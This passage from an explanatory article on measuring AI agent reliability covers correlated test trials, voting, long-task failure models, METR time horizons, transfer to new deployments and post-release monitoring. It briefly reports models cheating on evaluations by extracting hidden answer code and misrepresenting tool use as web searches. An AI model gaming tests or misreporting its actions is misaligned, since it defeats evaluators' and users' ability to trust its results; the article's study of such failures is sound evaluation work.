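With the doubt included, confidence never reaches 95%, and after about 250 trials further successes lower it. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a good agent fails on exactly 0.5% of requests. Such an agent has less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, whereas an agent whose trials either all succeed or all fail has a 98% chance, however many trials there are. If the good agent might never fail, confidence would instead rise to about 98% and stay there. Salako and Zhao think it possible that simple reactor protection software never fails, but not self-driving cars, because they rely on machine learning. A refund agent is more like the car in this respect.

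An isolated failure can help an assessor eventually become confident in the software, because it proves that the trials don't all succeed or fail together. But the assessor will need many more trials after the failure, and must have started with enough confidence in the software. If they initially thought positive correlation between trials was at least as likely as the software meeting its goal, no number of further successes will make them confident.

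Few people would believe the exact prior behind the last column, so a shop needn't reject an agent for passing too many trials. But the calculation shows that more trials of the same kind can't settle some doubts. If the scorer might be passing everything, the tester should test it on refunds known to be wrong. If the requests might be too easy, the tester should compare them with the shop's log. The model covers only correlation between one trial and the next. Shuffling B's 1,000 trials would make their order look random, but the sample would still contain only 20 types.

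### Retries and voting

Dependence between runs affects the remedies for an agent's failures, such as retries and majority votes, as much as it affects the tests. A retry works only if a check catches the first failure. Without one, the operator can run the agent three times and accept the majority answer. If the task is to issue a refund, each run has to propose the refund without paying it, because otherwise the customer may be paid three times.

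| Agent | One attempt | One retry, perfect check | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| D | 5% | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The vote fails when at least two of the three attempts fail. For A, the probability of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³. This assumes that the failed attempts give the same amount. If the amounts differ, there is no majority, and the operator can send the case to staff.

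D gains much less from voting than from a retry, because most of its failures occur on types it gets wrong 40% of the time, and a majority vote of three still gets those wrong 35% of the time. If an agent fails more than half of its attempts at a type of task, voting raises its failure rate. An agent that gets 60% of partial refunds in foreign currencies wrong would get 65% of them wrong by majority vote.

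Real checks miss some failures. If a check catches 80% of them, one retry reduces A's failure rate only to 1.2%, because a fifth of the original failures never trigger a retry. Improving the check would help more than adding a second retry. A good check is also useful for B, even though retrying isn't. If the check catches every failure and the operator sends a case to staff after two failures, nobody gets a wrong refund from either agent, but staff have to handle 5% of B's cases and only 0.25% of A's.

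A different agent might succeed where B always fails. Engineers have applied this idea to conventional software by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. Knight and Leveson tested it in 1986. Daniels and Tudor report that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, even though the programmers had worked separately.

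The variance formula explains how this can happen. Let p(x) now be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two programs fail together with probability E[p(x)²], which equals p² plus the variance of p(x). If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, two programs will fail together with probability greater than p², even if the teams never communicate.

Voting still helped. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton used the data from this experiment in 1997 to estimate that a majority of three versions would fail 5 to 9 times less often than a single version. If the versions were independent and each failed once in 1,000 runs, the majority would fail more than 300 times less often.

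Language models may have more in common than separate teams of programmers do, since their developers often train them on similar text. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on software, web research and document tasks. It measured each model separately, so its results give only an indication of how often models fail together. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 each failed on about 17% of the longer tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 2.8% of those tasks. But both did much better on document tasks than on the others, and allowing for that raises the figure to 3.3%. It would rise further if they also struggled with the same tasks within each area. GLM-4.5 Air did worst on web research, which was Llama 3.3 70B's best area, and Llama did very poorly on software. Allowing for these differences lowers their expected rate of joint failure from 15.1%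 to 13.4%.

So it is worth looking for a second model with different weaknesses, but average scores can't show how often two models fail on the same task. The shop can measure this by giving both agents the same 3,000 requests. If each agent fails on 60 and the failures are independent, both should fail on about one request. If both fail on 30, the second agent fails on half of the requests that the first one gets wrong.

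### Long tasks

The steps of a task can also depend on one another. The simplest model assumes that steps fail independently, that each has the same chance of failure, and that a single failure ruins the task. Under this model, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 70-step task about half the time. Ten steps that each fail 0.5% of the time would be enough to explain A's 5% failure rate.

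This model is called a constant hazard because the risk of failure at each step doesn't depend on how many steps the agent has completed. Khanal and colleagues tested it on 396 tasks, with three attempts at each, and divided the tasks into four groups by how long they would take a person. Average success with a standard agent loop fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, then rose slightly to 52.1% on longer ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents often break down on long tasks whose steps depend on one another.

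Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, but eight of their ten models did better than predicted on the 30-minute to 2-hour tasks, some only slightly. The prediction rests on their assumption that these tasks are four times as long as the short ones. Qwen3 30B, one of their examples, completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so its predicted rate on the longer ones is 0.758⁴, or 33%. It completed 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8%, against a prediction of 74.5%. The factor of four is also too low if length means human time, since every task in the longer group takes a person at least six times as long as any short one. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than predicted.

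The paper attributes the supposed excess to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. Persistence does make tasks fail more often if agents would otherwise recover from their mistakes. But if any mistake ruins the task, positive correlation makes failure less likely. For example, if each of two steps fails 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when the steps always fail together.

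A better explanation for the steep declines is that the long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it finished the first part of the task in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. If the hazard were constant, these rates should be equal, unless the first part was also longer in the longest tasks. The researchers also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

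The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit for unfinished work, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

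Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short segments, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards 92.9%. But 92.9% is its success rate on one short task. At that rate, four independent segments would all succeed only 74% of the time, so splitting alone could lower the success rate. Checking each segment and retrying the failures would help. With a perfect check and independent attempts, one retry per segment would raise the success rate to 98%.

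### METR's time horizons

METR's results can also be used to test the constant-hazard model. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. If the hazard is constant and the 50% horizon is h, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so the 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

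The measured ratios are much lower. METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR gives about 12 hours at 50% and a little over an hour at 80%, a ratio of about 0.1.

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon could mean that agents fail at a higher rate early in a task than later. It could also mean that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant throughout each task, but its 50% horizon is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its combined 50% horizon is about three hours and its combined 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

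An agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance on every task in the last group, only about a third of the variance would be random, which gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least about two-thirds. This is approximate, because METR now launches six runs per task and an agent can pass or fail all six by luck. With that ICC, six runs of one task are worth about 1.4 independent trials. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on each task of that length.

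The statistical method also contributes to the gap. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success rates, and a few failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too flat. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If one curve changed both horizons by that much for Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be close to 0.3, almost what a constant hazard predicts.

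Errors in estimated task length flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of the best models by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain. The choice of tasks matters even more. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The gap between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence about how risk changes during a task.

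Evaluations of newer models haven't resolved this question. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. In September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that used only five tasks. If results differ greatly between tasks, repeating those five won't give a precise average for others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that the capabilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

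A shop that needs 98% or 99% reliability can't tell from a 50% horizon whether an agent meets that standard. For GPT-5, fitting METR's type of curve to the two published points gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon gives two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Its tasks are also mostly about software, so the shop has to test complete refunds, including the longest ones its customers ask for.

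## Applying the result to other deployment contexts

A shop that has tested an agent on its own refunds knows how often the agent fails there, but a second shop using the same release may see a different failure rate. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system was far more reliable at some sites than at others. Nobody then knew how to describe an environment's "stress" well enough to convert one site's figure into another's.

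The conversion is easy for agents A and B. If B's five failing types make up 20% of requests at the second shop rather than 5%, B will fail on 20% of requests there, while A will still fail on 5%.

But A's figure carries over only if its failures don't depend on the conditions. A tester who records only the type of request can't tell Agent C from A, but C will fail on 20% of requests at the second shop if the ledger there is under maintenance 20% of the time instead of 5%.

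### Reweighting the measured rates

If the tester has measured p(x) for each set of conditions and knows the second shop's operational profile, q′(x), the predicted failure rate there is

p′ = Σ q′(x) p(x)

Suppose the ten types that agent D fails 40% of the time make up 25% of requests at the second shop, instead of 10%, while the ten that it fails 10% of the time still make up 10%. D's failure rate then rises from 5% to 0.25 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 11%.

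The prediction is also less precise than the original estimate. With 30 trials of each type, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.33 percentage points for the first shop and 0.73 for the second. The second figure is larger because a quarter of the second shop's requests are of types that the tester tried only 300 times in total.

Reweighting requires trials under every set of conditions that occurs at the second shop, and p(x) must be the same in both places. It's easy to violate the second requirement without noticing. For example, the agent that fails on 40% of voucher orders does so because 40% of them involve an expired voucher. If the second shop's vouchers expire sooner, and 80% of its voucher orders involve an expired voucher, the agent will fail on 80% of those orders. A tester who had recorded the expiry date would have predicted this correctly.

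The second shop can check the prediction with a few hundred trials on its own requests. If reweighting predicts a 5% failure rate and 30 of 300 trials fail, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the tester should look for an unrecorded difference between the shops. These trials also give an estimate that doesn't depend on the first shop, though 300 are too few to show that the agent meets a strict target unless almost none fail.

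### When rare conditions become common

Often the tester has only an upper bound on the overall failure rate, because a good agent fails too rarely to measure p(x) separately for each x. If no set of conditions is more than c times as frequent at the second shop as at the first, each term q′(x)p(x) is at most c times the old term q(x)p(x). The new failure rate is therefore at most c times the old one, and the old upper confidence bound multiplied by c holds for the new rate with the same confidence.

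B's failing types become four times as frequent, so its failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, the maximum under the rule. The rule is far too cautious for A, but a tester who doesn't know where the failures are can't rule out that the agent is like B. The rule also applies to changes within one shop. If returns of unwanted presents triple after Christmas and nothing else increases by more, a 0.1% bound on severe failures becomes 0.3%.

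*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a more exact method for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. These systems respond to several classes of incident, and engineers may be wrong about how common each class is. The method assumes that no test has failed. It considers every combination of failure rates for the classes that would have had at least a 5% chance of producing no failures in the tests, and takes the combination that would cause the most failures under the new mix of incidents. Since the set of combinations doesn't depend on the new mix, a tester can calculate bounds for any number of shops from the same trials without lowering the confidence level.

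In the worst case, the failures are in the classes that had the fewest tests relative to their share of the new usage profile. If class i had nᵢ tests and makes up a share q′ᵢ of that profile, the 95% bound is at most about three times the largest value of q′ᵢ/nᵢ.

Their example has five classes and 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate if the usage profile stays the same. The rarest class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class rises to 10.2% of use, it becomes 51 times as common, so the simple rule multiplies the bound by 51, to 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%, because six successes limit the class's own failure rate to at most 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

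Fixing this doesn't take many more tests. After 300 extra tests of the rare class, a shift of up to ten percentage points towards any one class raises the bound to at most about 0.23%. With 300 extra tests of every class, 1,500 in all, the bound stays at 0.1%. A shop that expects its business to change should test rare types more often than they appear in its log, then weight the results when it estimates the average.

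A condition with no tests is the worst case, because the agent could fail on it every time without affecting the record. The condition therefore adds its whole share of use to the bound. If 3% of the second shop's requests involve gift cards, which the first shop doesn't sell, gift cards alone could push the failure rate above the 2% target. After 59 successful trials with gift cards, the most they could add falls to about 0.15 percentage points. This works only if somebody has noticed that the second shop sells gift cards.

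Engineers have tried to get round that problem by looking inside the program. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a reliability bound according to how often each segment of code runs. If a simple program has two branches of equal length and the tests use them equally, a later change in the split doesn't raise the average bound. If the tests favour one branch by 99 to 1 and customers then use both equally, the bound rises 17-fold. The method assumes that a fault sits in one segment and is equally likely in every line. An agent has no such segments for most of its decisions, because the same language model handles vouchers, gift cards and everything else. The tester has to spread trials over conditions instead.

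Bishop also shows data from a commercial teleswitch whose reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. He suggests the drop may have come when field trials ended and full operation began. A pilot with a few friendly customers could mislead a shop in the same way.

### Twenty shops, or most shops

Suppose the vendor has 20 customers and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests at every one. The number of trials needed depends on what the vendor will do if the agent passes at some customers but not others.

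If the vendor will make the claim only when all 20 shops pass, 299 trials without a failure in each shop are enough, or 5,980 trials in total. If the claim is false, at least one shop has a failure rate of 1% or more. That shop has at most a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so the chance that all 20 shops pass is also at most 5%.

More often, the vendor will want to approve whichever shops pass. Then 299 trials each aren't enough. If all 20 shops had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly approving at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep it below 5%, the vendor can divide the 5% among the shops and allow each a 0.25% chance of wrongful approval:

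0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, so n ≥ 597

That makes 11,940 trials in all.

Both tests are very hard for even a good agent to pass. An agent that fails on 0.1% of requests in every shop has only a 0.25% chance of completing 5,980 trials without a failure. If each shop is approved separately after 597 trials without a failure, the agent would pass in about 11 of the 20 shops on average. If the vendor wants a single claim about all 20, it would do better to run 1,049 trials in each shop and allow up to five failures per shop. The same agent would then have about a 98% chance of passing in all 20, though the test would take 20,980 trials.

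A claim about future customers needs a different design, because the vendor can't test the agent in shops that aren't customers yet. For example, to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests in at least 95% of shops of a certain kind, the vendor would draw such shops at random and run 299 trials in each.

If the vendor could see each shop's true failure rate, 59 good shops would be enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. But a bad shop can pass by luck. If 5% of shops are bad, and each of those has up to a 4.95% chance of passing 299 trials, a randomly drawn shop passes with probability at most

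0.95 + 0.05 × 0.0495 = 0.9525

With 59 shops, the chance that all pass is up to 5.7%, which is slightly too high. It falls below 5% at 62 shops, for a total of 18,538 trials.

| Claim: failure rate below 1% | Shops | Trials per shop, no failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 20 listed shops, accepted together | 20 | 299 | 5,980 |
| In each listed shop, approved separately | 20 | 597 | 11,940 |
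| In at least 95% of a population of shops | 62, drawn at random | 299 | 18,538 |

If adding a shop cost nothing, it would be cheaper to test more shops with fewer trials in each. With 100 shops, 89 trials in each would be enough, or 8,900 in all. The calculation allows for bad shops that pass by luck, so the vendor doesn't have to be sure about each shop.

Drawing the shops at random is difficult because no list of future customers exists, and the vendor can test only in shops that give it access. Those that agree probably have tidier data and more patient staff than those that refuse. Several may also use the same order software, which would make them less varied than 62 unrelated shops. But the vendor can usually describe the shops it tested and say which of their features a new customer must share for the result to apply.

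### Test results compared with actual use

Test results are rarely checked against later real use, but OpenAI has published such a check for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with it. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

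OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If refund failures were as predictable, a shop with a 2% limit on them would want a forecast below about 1.3%. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

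On average, the simulation predicted no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one, and it came closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. So a simulation is most useful when behaviour changes a lot, which is also when a shop most needs a warning.

The errors could have come from a change in what users asked or from differences between the simulated system and the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, so getting p(x) wrong contributed more to them than getting q(x) wrong. With a perfect copy of the real system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Carefully reweighted test results can therefore still give inaccurate forecasts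 if the trials use unrealistic tools.

These were successive releases of one product, with similar users. The main study left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and developers who build on OpenAI's models. A repeat with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gives a better indication of what happens in another context. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. The same grader scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so any mistakes it made consistently wouldn't show up as forecast errors.

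Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on things that change, such as files and websites. To simulate its internal coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge then had to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some live services, compared with 11.6% without this information and access. A refund agent is easier to simulate because the shop can give it a copy of the order database.

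### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such behaviour from much smaller tests. They measure the probability that each request produces a bad answer, which may be tiny, instead of recording whether it did. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

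Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds. In the researchers' data, −log Q(n) tends to fall by the same factor each time n increases tenfold, so log(−log Q(n)) plotted against log n is roughly a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, if Q is 0.1% for 100 requests and 1% for 1,000, then −log Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern continues, Q is about 4.6% for 10,000 requests and 13% for 100,000.

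The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their misuse tests, about a third of forecasts were too low. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry about a rare behaviour, but much too rough to support a claim such as "below 0.1%".

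The method would not help much with an agent like B, whose failure probability is 0 on most request types and 1 on a few. If the test misses the failing types, every measured failure probability is 0 and there is no pattern to extend. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in actual use, so it can extend a result to more requests at the same shop but not to a different shop.

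Another problem is that measuring a 0.1% failure probability by repetition takes thousands of runs of each request. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most experiments by calculating the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. A refund can go wrong through many different sequences of messages and tool calls, so the shop has no single text whose probability it could calculate.

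### What survives an update

A new release is also a new context, even if the customers stay the same. Daniels and Tudor take the strict view that a reliability claim applies only to the version and hardware tested, and that any change means repeating the trials unless somebody can justify keeping the old results.

Trials run before a change can sometimes still count after it. Suppose the developer replaces the tool that converts currencies, and the software calls that tool only for orders that aren't in pounds. Trials with orders in pounds never used the old tool, so they still count. But if the developer also adds a description of the new tool to the prompt, the model reads that description on every request, so this reason for counting the trials no longer applies.

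A new model or a rewritten prompt can change p(x) for every x. The old success rates are then weak evidence by themselves, but the shop can still use its test requests, answer keys, operational profile and list of conditions that caused trouble before. It can give the old and new releases the same requests and count only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, the new release might fail on 12 requests that the old one got right and succeed on 4 that the old one got wrong. If the two were equally reliable, the chance of a split at least that bad for the new release would be about 4%. The tester should then check whether the 12 failures have anything in common.

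The old record can also serve as a prior. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a conservative Bayesian method for software that its developers believe is better than what it replaces. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) covers a similar case in which both systems have run without failure and there is evidence that the second is at least as reliable as the first.

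A simplified calculation shows how many tests this could save. Suppose the shop is 95% sure that the old release fails on at most 1% of requests and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. It can then be at least 85% sure that the new one fails on at most 1%, because the two doubts add up to no more than 15%. With the least favourable prior that fits this belief, the shop needs 120 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the new release fails on at most 2%. If it started only 50% sure that the new release met the 1% limit, it would need 291.

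The saving depends entirely on the 90%, and a vendor's statement that the new model is better isn't enough to support that figure, because vendors usually mean better on average across many kinds of work. The comparison on identical requests is better evidence, but the shop mustn't count the same trials again among the 120.

Customers also change what they ask for. Once they learn that the agent answers within a minute, they may request small refunds that they wouldn't have bothered staff about. In the ChatGPT study, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models in those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations for forecasts, but a seasonal business may also need last December's requests.

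Richard and colleagues propose defining when test evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The shop could decide that its claim expires when the model or prompt changes, when any type of request becomes twice as common, when untested conditions exceed 0.5% of requests, or after six months. The Princeton group also recommends retesting regularly, because an agent can get worse without anyone announcing a change.

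### Monitoring failures by condition

After release, the shop should log the conditions of every request, including its type, currency and language, the server load, and the version of the agent. Complaints are a poor way to count failures because customers who receive too much money seldom complain, so staff have to check a sample of refunds that nobody has questioned.

Staff are more likely to catch a failing type if they check one refund of each type than if they check the same number at random. Suppose one of the 100 types starts to fail every time after an update. The overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point. If staff check 100 refunds a month at random, they have a 37% chance of seeing none of that type in a given month. If they check one refund of each type, they find the failure in the first month. A type that fails 40% of the time is harder to catch, but checking one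 of each type every month gives them a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure within three months.

Some alarms will be false, because an agent that fails at random on 1% of requests will fail about one of the 100 checks each month. If the shop investigates a type only after two failures in three months, such an agent has only about a 3% chance of setting off an alarm in that time. A type that always fails will still set off an alarm after two months. The shop should investigate severe failures the first time they occur.

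When the live failure rate is higher than the forecast, the tester can use the log to help find out why. Suppose the test predicted 1.5% and the live rate is 3%. The tester reweights the old values of p(x) by this month's requests and gets 1.8%. The change in the mix of requests accounts for 0.3 points, and the other 1.2 come from chance, changes in p(x) or errors in the test. With small samples, the tester should rule out chance before looking for a cause.

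A gradual release leaves staff fewer refunds to check during early monitoring. The shop could give the agent 10% of its refunds in the first month, or 250, and have staff check them all. If none are wrong, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is 1.2%, provided that the shop chose the 250 at random. If it gave the agent only the simplest cases, the bound applies only to those.

### Limits, checks and human review

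Some safeguards work without an estimate of p(x). If the payment system caps payments at £200 per order and £5,000 a day, the agent can't pay out more than £5,000 a day by mistake, whatever customers ask for. The cap works equally well in a second shop, as long as the payment system there enforces it and the agent can't change it.

Restricting the agent's scope also makes the statistics easier. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) give two examples, a self-moving crane in a factory and a heavy truck in an open mine. Such vehicles may have strict safety requirements, but their simple, protected surroundings make them easier to develop and assess. If the second shop sends all gift-card requests to staff, it removes the three percentage points that gift cards could have added to the bound.

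Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time, based only on its record in that class. A long record of correct refunds is no evidence that the agent can safely change customers' addresses.

Design evidence is strongest for the conventional parts of the system. A developer can inspect and thoroughly test the code that calculates a partial refund, and the result holds in any shop with the same rules. But testing that code doesn't show that the model will choose the right order or understand the customer. The developer's good record is again only weak evidence about the model.

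A second program that checks the agent's work may help more, but the tester has to measure what share of errors it catches, and that share can differ from shop to shop. Suppose a check catches 95% of ordinary errors but only 20% of voucher errors. It then catches 80% of all failures in a shop where vouchers account for a fifth of them, but 35% in a shop where vouchers account for four-fifths.

The same applies to human reviewers. Richard and colleagues warn that having a human operator doesn't guarantee oversight, because opaque agents that keep changing are hard to understand, and agents that delegate work to other agents leave less time to intervene. Reviewers also have to check a refund before it is paid, and a rejection has to stop the payment. The shop can test how well its reviewers catch wrong refunds by mixing known wrong ones in with the real refunds. Even if they catch all of the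 first 20, they could still be missing up to 13.9% of wrong refunds.

Whether to review every refund depends on the failure rate. Suppose a review costs £1 and catches 80% of failures, each of which would otherwise cost £50, and staff then process the rejected refunds at £4 each. Before subtracting the £1, a review saves an average of £1.84 if the agent fails on 5% of requests but only 37p if it fails on 1%, so reviewing every refund is worth the money only at the higher rate. But if most of the failures at the lower rate are in one type of request, the shop can review only that type.
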